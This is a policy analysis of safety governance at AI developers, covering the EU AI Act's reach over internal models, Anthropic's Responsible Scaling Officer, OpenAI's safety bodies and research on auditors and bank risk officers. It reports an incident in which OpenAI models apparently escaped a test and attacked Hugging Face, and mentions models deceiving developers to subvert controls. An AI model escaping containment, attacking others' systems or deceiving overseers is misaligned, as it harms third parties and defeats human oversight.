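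The 6% figure comes from EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*. The code's column shows the arrangement that qualifies for the presumption of compliance.

### Models used only inside the company

A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Whether the AI Act covers such models became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role".

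The case against coverage rests on the Act's wording. The duties for general-purpose models fall on companies that place them on the EU market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point, and Article 2(6) excludes models that exist solely for scientific research and development. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, therefore doubts that the EU's reporting rules apply to the internal model. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, a German article drawing on Euronews reporting, cites specialists with similar doubts about whether the Act applies at all.

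A Commission official disagrees in the same article, arguing that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. The Act's text gives this view some support, because the exclusion for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. However, that phrase seems to describe planned trials, and nobody at OpenAI planned the breakout.

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from Apollo Research, analyses four broader arguments that the Act could cover internal use. They are based on Article 2(1), which covers sellers in the EU, organisations there that use AI systems, and foreign companies whose systems produce output for use there.

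Whether the Act covers an internal model depends largely on what the model does. One of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service and do not affect people's rights. A model that summarises meetings would usually qualify, but it is much harder to argue that writing training code for the next commercial release is inessential. The argument for coverage is therefore stronger for models that staff rely on every day than for models still under test, like the one in the Hugging Face incident.

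In places, the code goes further than the Act's wording. Signatories agree to continue developing or using a model only if its risks are acceptable, and to track serious incidents throughout the model's life. But the full risk assessment and the report to the AI Office are due before release, so they may never be required for a model that doesn't reach the market.

Incident reporting is uncertain for the same reason. Under the code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once it knows its model was involved. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report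 on another incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

The American laws, by contrast, plainly cover unreleased models but require developers to report only a narrow set of incidents. A developer's framework must address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of those risks, normally every three months. But most of the incidents they must report involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which New York defines as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The rest involve a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer might not have to report a model that broke into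 another company's servers but injured nobody, even if the developer's own safety officer considered it the worst incident of the year.

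## Who holds these jobs at AI developers, and to whom do they answer?

Because the laws leave these posts largely to the companies, a safety officer's power depends on company policy and on who controls the board. At Anthropic, a single officer can hold up a model. At OpenAI, a group of staff advises the chief executive, who decides, but a board committee can stop a release. Both companies have a recognisable second line of oversight, but the third line, internal audit, is much harder to find.

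### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It makes one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), responsible for carrying it out. The RSO approves decisions to develop or deploy models on the basis of the company's risk assessments, checks major contracts against the policy and monitors whether the safety work has enough resources. The RSO also proposes amendments, interprets the policy where its meaning is unclear and receives reports of violations.

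This is a lot of power for a second-line post. Anthropic has something close to the signature rule that Tarn's officer would have needed to stop a release. But the same person helps write the policy, interprets it, applies it to each model and hears complaints about how it was applied.

Anthropic publishes its overall view of the danger from its models in a Risk Report every three to six months. Staff experts draft the report and other staff criticise it. The chief executive and the RSO then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what should happen to any plans that depend on it. After deciding, they must send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Including the criticism is a good rule because it lets directors see which objections the two executives rejected, though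 only after the decision has been made.

At least 200 employees, roughly 4% of Anthropic's staff of about 5,300, must also receive the complete report. The staff figure comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock-market prospectus. Other staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Readers of the complete report may well notice a mistake that two executives missed, but they have no vote under the policy.

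The board and the trust must approve a Risk Report only when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models create much of the same danger anyway. A company under competitive pressure will find that argument tempting, so it makes sense to require approval from outside management. But the policy does not specify who decides whether the argument played a major role. Since the RSO interprets the policy, the RSO and the chief executive could end up deciding whether they need approval.

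Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, suggest a simpler trigger, which is to require the board's approval before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain level of capability. They think this would be a relatively small burden. The requirement would still depend on measuring capability correctly, but executives would find it harder to argue about a test score than about their own reasons for a decision.

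The policy also has no procedure for a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO. The report goes to both for approval, which suggests that either can block it. Mowshowitz reads an earlier version similarly in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counting the chief science officer and the chief executive among those with a veto. But an RSO who refused to approve a report would be opposing the head of the company, with no written route for taking the dispute to the board.

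Not every release comes with a Risk Report. At the 2026 pace of one major launch about every 40 days, Anthropic would launch two to four models between reports. It must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but the requirement to send the board a decision along with the staff's criticism applies only to Risk Reports. For most releases, the RSO's approval is therefore the main formal check in the policy.

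### A chief scientist as safety officer

AI Productivity reported that Jared Kaplan, a physicist and one of Anthropic's seven co-founders, took over as RSO from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, when the company overhauled the policy in October 2024. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, also names Kaplan in its account of Anthropic's reporting rules. He still appears to be the RSO, although the July 2026 policy does not name anyone.

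Kaplan is also Anthropic's chief science officer. He guides its long-term research and, with other senior technical staff, oversees the development of its models, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). He therefore has both a first-line and a second-line job, since as RSO he judges whether the risks of models he helped to oversee are acceptable. The three lines model allows some mixing of those two lines, but nobody in Kaplan's position could give the board independent assurance.

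Kaplan's research role would also rule him out as the executive who monitors risk under the EU code's suggested arrangement. Anthropic could give that duty to someone other than the RSO or defend a different arrangement. It covers its legal obligations in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so it need not rely on the RSO for the code.

Having someone like Kaplan in the post has clear advantages. A chief scientist knows roughly what a new model ought to be able to do, so he would be more likely than a compliance lawyer to find Tarn's score of 14 suspicious. He already has access to the training runs. If a test needs more computing power, he can probably arrange it within days, whereas a newcomer from a bank would have to ask the people whose work the test might delay. A co-founder is also hard to dismiss. An outsider with more formal independence might never hear about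 the meeting where managers chose the release date.

Seniority also creates conflicts of interest. Under the arrangements in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Kaplan is one of the co-founders who will together control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which gives him a say in electing some of the directors who supervise him. The founders have promised to donate 80% of their personal wealth, which weakens the financial motive to approve a release but doesn't reduce a scientist's ordinary reluctance to believe that his own project has gone wrong.

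These conflicts would matter less if someone who had not built the models regularly checked the RSO's decisions. Anthropic promises a regular internal review of how it carries out the policy, but the policy does not specify who does the review, how independent they are or who receives their findings. An annual outside review covers only procedure. The policy also does not specify who appoints the RSO, sets their pay or can remove them. This may matter little in practice for a co-founder, but a less powerful successor would have no written protection.

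### How a noncompliance report travels

An engineer at Anthropic who believes the company has broken its scaling policy can report it by name or anonymously. According to AIWI, an outside service called NAVEX handles the anonymous reports. Anthropic must offer a choice of recipients, including the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. The company must then investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms and record what it found.

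The board receives a quarterly update on all such reports, whether or not the investigators substantiated them. It hears about a report promptly only if the investigators substantiate it and it involves a material safety risk, so they largely determine how fast the directors find out. If they wrongly reject the engineer's report, the board could hear about it three months later, by which time Anthropic might have launched two more models.

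Under the July 2026 rules, a report about the RSO's own conduct must go to at least one board member. According to AIWI, an earlier version sent complaints about Kaplan to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. She also chairs the board, so sending them to her would still comply. But she is an executive, co-founded the company with Kaplan, and is the sister of Dario Amodei, the chief executive, who shares in the RSO's most important decisions. A director who doesn't work at the company would be a better choice.

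The route may have improved since. Anthropic (2026) lists a March update to the reporting rules that added channels and gave staff an informal way to ask whether something might be a breach. The scaling policy still has no rule for complaints about the chief executive, even though he and the RSO jointly decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. An engineer could take such a complaint to the RSO or another executive, either of whom may be reluctant to investigate their boss.

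The reporting rules protect staff from retaliation, but they cover only breaches of the scaling policy. AIWI points out that Anthropic leaves other misconduct to separate policies, which were not public when AIWI wrote. The scaling policy has also become harder to breach, because earlier versions tied particular capabilities to particular safeguards, while the current one relies much more on the quality of the company's arguments. Mowshowitz regards it as a plan that rests on trust, since Anthropic can change it at any time.

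This matters to someone reporting a faulty test. A tester at Tarn could point to the number in the framework, show that the real score was above it and demand the extra safeguards. A tester at Anthropic might have to argue that the company had not met one of its policy's general expectations, such as putting "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk. The RSO would then have authority to decide whether the complaint described a breach.

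### The board and the trust above the officer

If the RSO and the chief executive disagree, the board is the obvious place to settle it. According to Anthropic's prospectus, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trustees are meant to be financially disinterested and to have expertise in fields including AI safety and national security. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

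The trust's majority is also less secure than it appears. The trust chooses three of the seven directors, and the other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, choose another three, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, must consent to appointing or removing that director. If the committee refused every candidate, the trust would have chosen only three of the six sitting directors.

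Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Standard, explains that Nasdaq normally expects such committees to be independent of management but exempts "controlled companies", and that Anthropic is using the exemption. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. People who work at Anthropic or helped to found it could therefore make the final decision in a serious dispute.

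The same report describes a safety and risk committee on the board. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an Anthropic executive, so the committee is a sensible place to send an RSO's objection or an auditor's findings. The July policy, which predates the prospectus, assigns duties to the whole board and does not mention the committee.

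Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. No document can settle that in advance, but written rules can make an objection harder or easier to ignore. Anthropic's rules do not yet require the chief executive to explain to the safety and risk committee why he overrode an objection.

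### A stock listing brings a different kind of audit

Anthropic became a public company on 19 November 2026, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Public companies have auditors, but those auditors mostly examine financial reporting, so the listing does not by itself solve the audit problem.

Under US law, the managers of a listed company must assess its controls over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, an outside accounting firm must also give an opinion on those controls. A newly listed company generally has until its second annual report to meet these requirements. It also needs an audit committee of independent directors, even if it qualifies for the exemption for controlled companies. The New York Stock Exchange also requires an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, which Anthropic chose, does not.

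A financial auditor might check whether Anthropic recorded a customer's payment in the right quarter, or whether one employee could both create a supplier's account and approve payments to it. The auditor could do this perfectly and not learn that a test of a model's hacking ability had stopped the model after ten seconds.

Anthropic seems to have internal auditors, or to be planning for them. An advertisement for a compliance job there, copied by the job board Weekday, lists one duty as giving "Internal Audit" a clear view of the compliance programme's health and main risks. This suggests that the auditors' work extends beyond the accounts, but it does not establish that they examine model tests or the RSO's decisions.

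The one overlap between financial and safety audit is in what a listed company tells investors about its safety controls. If those statements are misleading, the company can face liability under securities law, so its lawyers and auditors have a reason to check them. They are checking only that the statements are true, so a company with a weak control can pass by describing it accurately.

The listing could still make a proper safety audit easier to set up. Once a company has a head of audit who can report to independent directors, the board can extend that person's remit to the safety framework and pay for technical specialists. The board would have to choose to do this, but it would be much quicker than building a third line from nothing.

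### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

OpenAI divides the equivalent powers differently. Its leadership appoints senior staff to a Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which reviews the evidence about a model's dangerous abilities and the safeguards against them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, the group makes recommendations and the chief executive or a delegate decides.

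The SAG has less formal power than Anthropic's RSO because it can't block anything. A group still has some advantages over a single officer, even though all its members work for the chief executive they advise. They can notice different problems, and a chief executive who rejects a formal recommendation from several senior colleagues will find it harder to claim later that nobody objected.

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has the stronger power. It is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. OpenAI restructured in October 2025 and made formal commitments about the committee to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The SSC can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission,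 not shareholders' financial interests.

The undertakings also bar the SSC's chair from sitting on the company's board, although the chair can observe its meetings. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, held the post at the time. This separation is useful but limited, since most of the foundation's other directors also sat on the company's board.

OpenAI's arrangement is better than Anthropic's in one respect. People outside management have explicit power to stop any release, and OpenAI cannot remove that power just by publishing a new framework, because it promised the arrangement to public officials. Anthropic's scaling policy requires board approval only when the marginal-risk argument is important. The board could intervene in other cases under its general authority over the company, but it would have to take the initiative.

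Anthropic's arrangement is better in another respect, because the RSO works at the company every day. The members of OpenAI's SSC are part-time directors who rely on staff to tell them what is happening. They can demand information, but they have to know what to ask for. If the SAG receives a two-page summary with a wrong score in it, the SSC will probably receive the same wrong score in a shorter summary. An internal audit team reporting to the SSC could help with this problem.

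| Body | Who appoints it | Whom it answers to | What it can block | Who can overrule it | Does it check its own work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSO | Not specified in the policy | Not specified; shares Risk Report decisions with the board and trust | Development and deployment decisions | The board | Yes, while the chief scientist is RSO |
| Anthropic's board | The trust and other shareholders | The trust and other shareholders | Any company decision | The trust or shareholders, by replacing directors | Partly, since two top executives are members |
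| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | No one in management | Risk Reports that lean on marginal risk | Founders and employees acting together | No |
| OpenAI's SAG | OpenAI's leadership | The chief executive | Nothing | The chief executive | Partly, since members are senior staff |
| OpenAI's SSC | The foundation's board | The foundation's board | Any release | The foundation's board | Mostly no, but members may also be company directors |

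The rows for OpenAI describe the arrangements of 2025.

Formal power over a chief executive is of little use if the people who hold it cannot withstand the reaction to using it. Stokel-Walker recalls that when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, he returned four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The SSC's power to halt one model may be easier to use because it is narrower than the power to dismiss a chief executive.

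### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The other large developers gave much less detail in the frameworks they published in 2025. Under Google DeepMind's February framework, plans for handling dangerous capabilities went to internal councils, including one for artificial general intelligence safety. Meta's framework left decisions to senior managers after a review by staff from several disciplines. xAI's August framework assigned "risk owners" to areas such as weapons and loss of control. Owning a risk is a first-line duty, so these owners would still need someone else to challenge them.

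Microsoft gave the decision to the executives in charge of its AI governance programme, and placed its framework under the company's existing internal audit and board oversight. As written, this is the closest any of the four came to a third line. Microsoft has been a listed company for decades and already had an audit department. The framework does not show how much that department does about AI, or whether an auditor has ever examined the records of a model test.

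### What scores for the frameworks can measure

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. The governance criteria include an internal audit function, a central risk function and designated people who can challenge management.

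Total scores for the twelve frameworks ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practices from all twelve would have scored 52%, much higher than any of them but still well short of the standard.

A score of this kind can be too low or too high. Someone who read only Anthropic's scaling policy would find no mention of an internal audit function, even though the company's job advertisement mentions one. Microsoft could get credit for one sentence about auditors who may never have looked at a model. Readers also can't tell from a document whether an officer has time to read transcripts or has ever refused to approve something.

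The scores are still useful because it is harder for a developer to drop a practice it has publicly promised than one it only follows internally. If a developer's framework promises an audit team and the developer closes that team without amending the framework, a state attorney general could have grounds to act.

The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, two months after the study, and amended it four times by July. The rewrite introduced the Risk Reports and removed the implied promise to pause if the company could not keep risks acceptably low. Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but came to see it more favourably because it added transparency. They object, however, that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. An April amendment gave the trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports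 and to approve the reviewers. None of the four amendments gave an internal auditor any role.

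## What makes auditors and risk officers effective?

A published framework can show that a developer has a safety officer, but not whether the officer makes any difference. Researchers have studied that question for company auditors and bank risk officers, where they have decades of accounts, share prices and court cases to examine. The best-supported findings are that skill matters and that a formal reporting line to the board does little by itself. Banks with powerful risk officers and active risk committees also did better in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Most of this evidence is correlational, and none of it comes from AI developers.

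### The causal problem

If companies with strong risk officers have fewer disasters, the officers may be preventing some disasters. Or cautious companies may hire stronger officers and also take fewer risks, in which case the officers might be contributing nothing.

Companies with strong risk officers can have far fewer disasters simply because cautious companies are more likely to have such officers. Suppose 80 of 100 cautious companies have a strong officer, as do 20 of 100 bold ones, and disasters strike 5% of the cautious companies and 20% of the bold ones, whatever their officers do. Disasters would then strike 8% of the companies with a strong officer and 17% of those without one.

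| | Cautious companies | Bold companies | Disasters per 100 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong officer | 80, with 4 disasters | 20, with 4 disasters | 8 |
| Weak officer | 20, with 1 disaster | 80, with 16 disasters | 17 |

Strong officers appear to halve the risk, although in this example they have no effect at all.

The bias can also make risk officers look less effective than they are. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, a study of American banks, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) point out that a bank planning to take large risks may hire a strong officer because it needs one.

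An experiment avoids both problems because the researcher randomly assigns auditors to different conditions. But researchers can't randomly assign audit teams to real companies, so they give auditors a written case and ask what they would report. These experiments provide better evidence about causes, but only about how auditors respond to written cases.

### Skill and independence in internal audit

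Ege's dissertation, *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (2013; journal version 2015), examined whether companies with better audit teams had fewer executives who broke the law. It used 1,398 annual observations of 617 companies between 2000 and 2009. Ege counted a year as one of misconduct if regulators accused executives of deliberate illegal acts, such as accounting fraud or bribery, or if shareholders did so in a lawsuit that the company settled.

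The audit data came from a benchmarking survey by the Institute of Internal Auditors. Ege combined six factors into a quality score: the auditors' experience, certification and training; the team's size and reporting line; and whether the company used audit jobs to train future managers.

Companies whose teams scored one standard deviation above average, higher than roughly five teams in six, had about 30% less risk of misconduct. For an otherwise typical company, the estimated chance was 1.1% a year, compared with 1.6% for one with an average score. The rate across the whole sample was higher, at roughly one observation in ten, because some companies were much riskier than the typical one.

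When Ege tested skill and objectivity separately, only skill had a clear link to misconduct. Of the six components, only professional certification did. Independence may still matter, because Ege had few companies for comparison where the auditors didn't formally report to the board's audit committee. They did so in 87% of the observations, and in more than 90% from 2004 onwards.

The main weakness of this result is that well-run companies may hire both good auditors and honest executives. Ege controlled for several signs of good governance, including the board's independence and the accounting expertise of its audit committee. Ege also found that companies had less skilled auditors than similar companies during their misconduct, and hired more experienced and better certified ones after it came to light. The later hiring suggests that boards think skilled auditors help, or want regulators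 to think so, but it doesn't show that the auditors succeed.

Ege then looked for an instrument, meaning something that affects the quality of a company's auditors and affects misconduct only through that quality. Neither of the two candidates worked. When the instrument was the average audit quality of other companies in the same industry, the link between audit quality and misconduct disappeared. The other candidate, a listing on the New York Stock Exchange, which requires internal audit, did not predict audit quality. The causal claim therefore rests on the control variables, which may miss traits that are hard to measure, such as a chief executive's honesty.

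Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality*, measured independence more carefully, using survey responses from the heads of audit at 189 Fortune 1000 companies for the 2009 financial year. In earlier work by three of them, 96% of heads of audit agreed that the internal auditor reports to the audit committee, so that question could not distinguish independent auditors from the rest. The researchers therefore compared how much influence the committee and management each had over the audit team. They measured skill by the average hourly cost of the team's budgeted resources.

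The study measured the quality of the company's accounts, partly by looking at abnormal accruals. Accruals are income and costs that a company records before cash changes hands. They are abnormal when they are larger or smaller than the company's ordinary business would explain, which may mean that managers are manipulating the figures.

They found that skill and independence improved the accounts only in combination. An auditor has to find a problem and then be willing to report it, so the chance that the board hears about a problem is the chance that the auditor finds it multiplied by the chance that the auditor reports it once found. If auditors find 80% of problems but report only 10% of what they find, the board hears about 8%. If they find 90% and still report 10% of those, the board hears about 9%. If they find 80% but report half of those, the board hears about 40%.

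This study also cannot show that better auditors cause better accounts. It covers a single year, so it could not track how a company's accounts changed as its audit team improved. A company that pays for expensive auditors may also pay for good accountants, who would produce better accounts without help from audit. Abnormal accruals are also only an estimate, and an honest company with an unusual year can look suspicious.

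Ege tested for the same combined effect on misconduct and did not find it. The difference may come from how the studies measured independence. Abbott and colleagues have the better measure, because a formal reporting line is a poor guide to who has influence. Ege's outcome is more serious, since bribery by an executive does more harm than an unusual accrual. Both studies support hiring skilled auditors. Independence probably matters too, but the evidence for it is weaker and depends on measuring who actually has influence.

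Research from other countries is mixed. In Malaysia, *Internal audit function, board quality and financial reporting quality* initially linked better internal audit to more abnormal accruals, contrary to expectation. Companies with messy accounts may have invested more in audit, which would be the reverse bias that Ellul and Yerramilli describe. A British study, *Internal audit quality and earnings management*, advises companies to focus on the auditors' competence. *CEO involvement in selecting CAE, internal audit competency and independence* found high-quality reporting only where the chief executive had no part in appointing the head of audit. That makes it more troubling that Anthropic's scaling policy does not specify who appoints its Responsible Scaling Officer.

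These studies compare better and worse audit teams, but Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues (2020) asked whether an audit helps at all. In *Are Internal Audits Associated with Reductions in Perceived Risk?*, they compared audited business units with similar unaudited units of the same company. This helps isolate the audit's effect, because the units share a board and much of the same culture. Managers of the audited units reported a larger fall in risk and a larger improvement in performance.

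However, the ratings came from the managers themselves, who may feel safer after an audit whether or not they are. Auditors also tend to choose units that look risky, and some of those would have improved without an audit.

### Pressure on auditors who report to the board

In an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors, those who reported to the audit committee rated the risk of fraud lower than those who reported to management (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010, *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*). This contradicts the usual argument for reporting to the board, that an auditor can speak more freely to directors than to the managers under review.

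The auditors saw more personal danger in taking a high rating to the committee. One plausible reason is that a manager who is warned privately can correct the problem quietly, while a warning to the board embarrasses managers the auditor still has to work with.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the reporting line changed the ratings. But the experiment cannot show how auditors behave when they have found an actual fraud, know the people involved, and might get into trouble for staying silent.

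In a 2015 survey of 494 North American heads of audit, more than half said they had been told to omit or change an important finding at least once, according to the Journal of Accountancy. 49% had been told not to audit a high-risk area. The pressures ranged from staff and budget cuts to physical threats, according to the Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (2015). People with a grievance may have been more willing to respond, and "at least once" could mean once in thirty years. Even so, the respondents were heads of audit, who should be the hardest auditors to intimidate.

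A formal reporting line to the board may also hide who really controls internal audit. Ege quotes an audit committee member who said the company's director of internal audit "technically" answered to the committee's chair, but added, "In reality, he reports to the CEO."

Even a softened warning to the board reaches someone who can overrule the chief executive, so none of this is a reason to have safety auditors report to managers instead. But the board has to protect the person who brings bad news, by controlling their pay and dismissal and by asking questions that force a direct answer. At Tarn, an auditor would find it harder to soften the answer to "How many failed runs did you read?" than to "Are you comfortable with the hacking test?", which invites a polite reply.

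### Auditors who hope to become managers

Many companies use internal audit as a training post. A promising employee spends a few years checking other departments, learns how the business works, and moves into management. *Rotational Internal Audit Programs and Financial Reporting Quality* (Christ, Masli and colleagues, 2015) cites an Institute of Internal Auditors report which found that most Fortune 500 companies did this systematically.

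Auditors who expect to move into management may hesitate to criticise a future boss. Christ and colleagues interviewed 11 heads of audit and two audit committee chairs, then tested what they learned against company data. Companies that rotated their auditors into management had significantly less reliable financial reports. The difference was smaller where the audit team had consistent leadership or where the audit committee supervised it well. However, companies that rotate auditors may differ in other ways that affect their accounts.

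Experiments give some support to the view that ambition is to blame. In *An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground* (2018), Hoos, Messier and colleagues gave 79 auditors from the gaming industry a case in which management and the audit committee disagreed about a major investment. When the audit job was a training post for future managers, the auditors made recommendations closer to what management wanted. If auditors in these posts reported to senior management, their risk ratings also moved towards management's view. When the job was not a training post, the reporting line made no significant difference to the ratings.

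Hoos and colleagues were surprised to find that auditors gave more favourable recommendations to the audit committee than to management, even though management wanted the investment. This resembles the finding by Norman and colleagues that auditors soften bad news for the board. Hoos and colleagues also describe a 2013 experiment by Rose, Rose and Norman in which auditors who expected to move into senior management were less objective, and giving the audit committee more power made objectivity worse. Auditors may want to please whoever controls their promotion, including directors.

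Experiments disagree on whether it matters that a company uses internal audit as a training post for future managers. Chacko (2020), in *The Effects of Internal Audit Management Training Ground and Reporting Relationships*, compared career auditors with auditors on their way to management. The two groups' ratings of fraud risk and control risk did not differ significantly, whether they reported to the chair of the audit committee or to the chief financial officer. This may mean that there is no effect, or that the written case was too artificial to reveal one. By contrast, *Internal audit characteristics and managerial discretion in financial reporting*, which replicated and extended an earlier experiment, found that participants' views of how likely managers were to manipulate earnings depended on whether audit was a training post.

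One advantage of rotation is that managers listen to the auditors. In *The Value to Management of Using the Internal Audit Function*, Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues (2018) surveyed 355 heads of audit, who thought senior managers were more likely to act on recommendations from auditors in a training post. Two experiments with executives and online participants confirmed this. The main reason was that people assumed these auditors had more natural ability. In a 2020 study of audited business units, Carcello and colleagues also found that perceived risk fell more at companies that used audit as a training post.

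Companies therefore face a trade-off between auditors who will deliver bad news and auditors whom managers respect enough to obey. A permanent head of audit with a rotating staff is a reasonable compromise, because the head has no future management job to protect and the staff bring recent knowledge of the business. This arrangement also fits what Christ and colleagues found about consistent leadership.

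### Powerful risk officers at banks

Ellul and Yerramilli studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They combined six facts from each bank's public filings for 1994 to 2009 into a Risk Management Index, to find out whether the bank's risk officer had real power or was there to satisfy supervisors.

| Ingredient of the index | How common it was in the sample |
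|---|---|
| The bank has a chief risk officer | 80.6% of annual observations |
| The risk officer is an executive officer | 40.2% |
| The risk officer is among the five highest-paid executives | 20.5% |
| The risk officer's pay, without shares and options, compared with the chief executive's total pay | 31.3% on average |
| An independent director on the board's risk committee has financial experience | 30.7% |
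| The risk committee meets more often than the average one | 43.9% |

The pay figures are partly estimates, since companies have to disclose pay only for their five highest-paid executives. The researchers combined the six ingredients using principal component analysis, which weights them so that a single number captures as much of their shared variation as possible. This meant the researchers didn't have to decide which ingredient matters most. However, a large weight reflects how closely an ingredient moves with the others, and may have little to do with preventing losses.

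Their main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days, about 13 days a year. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had about 11% less tail risk in 2007 and 2008, along with fewer bad loans and better stock returns. Their return on assets was higher by 89% of the sample average for those two years, though Ellul and Yerramilli urge caution about the size of these effects.

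The study doesn't establish which decisions helped the banks with strong risk management do better. Their risk officers may have kept them away from risky mortgage securities, but the link between strong risk management and smaller holdings of these securities stopped being statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the very largest banks holding a disproportionate amount of them.

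The crisis results compare one bank with another, so a cautious culture could explain them. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore also compared each bank with itself over the years 1995 to 2010, which removes the effect of any culture that stays the same. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, its tail risk was about 13% lower the following year. For an average bank, that would reduce the typical loss on its worst days from 4.7% to about 4.1%.

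A change in culture could still mislead the researchers, since a new chief executive might cut risk and promote the risk officer in the same year. They therefore used other banks' reforms as an instrument, measuring how much banks of similar size strengthened their risk management between 1998 and 2000, after Russia's financial crisis and a major change in American banking law. Those reforms may have pushed a bank to strengthen its own risk management, but its appetite for risk should not have caused them.

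The link to lower risk held in this test, so the study is stronger evidence of causation than Ege's. It is still not conclusive, because banks of similar size faced the same new law and many of the same markets, which could have affected their risk in other ways. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changing attitudes to risk cannot explain the whole result.

They also found that banks rarely learned from a bad experience. The banks with the highest tail risk in 1998 had weaker risk management than others over the following decade, and they did not strengthen it any faster. A company that has had a serious incident may therefore be likely to have another, unless something outside its usual culture forces a change.

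A chief risk officer's standing seems to matter more than whether a bank has one. Only 40% of the banks had one in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, so having one can't explain why some did better than others. When Ellul and Yerramilli split the index, the officer's relative pay was the main factor linked to higher return on assets in the crisis. Board oversight was the main factor linked to fewer bad loans, lower tail risk and better stock returns. But when they compared each bank with itself over the longer period, neither part on its own was reliably linked to tail risk. A powerful officer and an attentive board may work best together, as skill and independence did for auditors.

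Keys and colleagues (2009), whom Ellul and Yerramilli cite, found a similar pattern among mortgage lenders. Fewer of a lender's mortgages defaulted when its risk manager received a larger share of the top five executives' pay. Pay is a convenient measure of power, but it may also reflect talent, and a talented risk manager could reduce defaults without much power.

*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had better stock returns and return on equity during the crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive. This is more encouraging than the experiments with auditors, but the banks again chose their own reporting lines. A board that insists on hearing from the risk officer is probably attentive in other ways too, which could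 explain the better performance.

Ellul and Yerramilli found no link between their risk management index and stock returns in ordinary years. Shareholders rewarded good risk management only once the crisis came. A listed AI developer should therefore not expect investors to reward it for having a strong safety officer before a crisis, and the officer's budget will be easiest to cut when nothing has gone wrong for a while.

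### What carries over to AI developers

The findings about human behaviour apply best to AI developers. An auditor at an AI developer has a career to protect and colleagues to face, and so has the same reasons to soften a warning as an auditor at a casino. The temptation may be greater in AI, because most of the few people qualified to audit model tests come from research teams and may want to return to them. An engineer who spends a year in audit before going back to model training is in the position that worries Christ and colleagues. A developer could make head of audit a permanent position and promise returning engineers a job outside the teams they reviewed.

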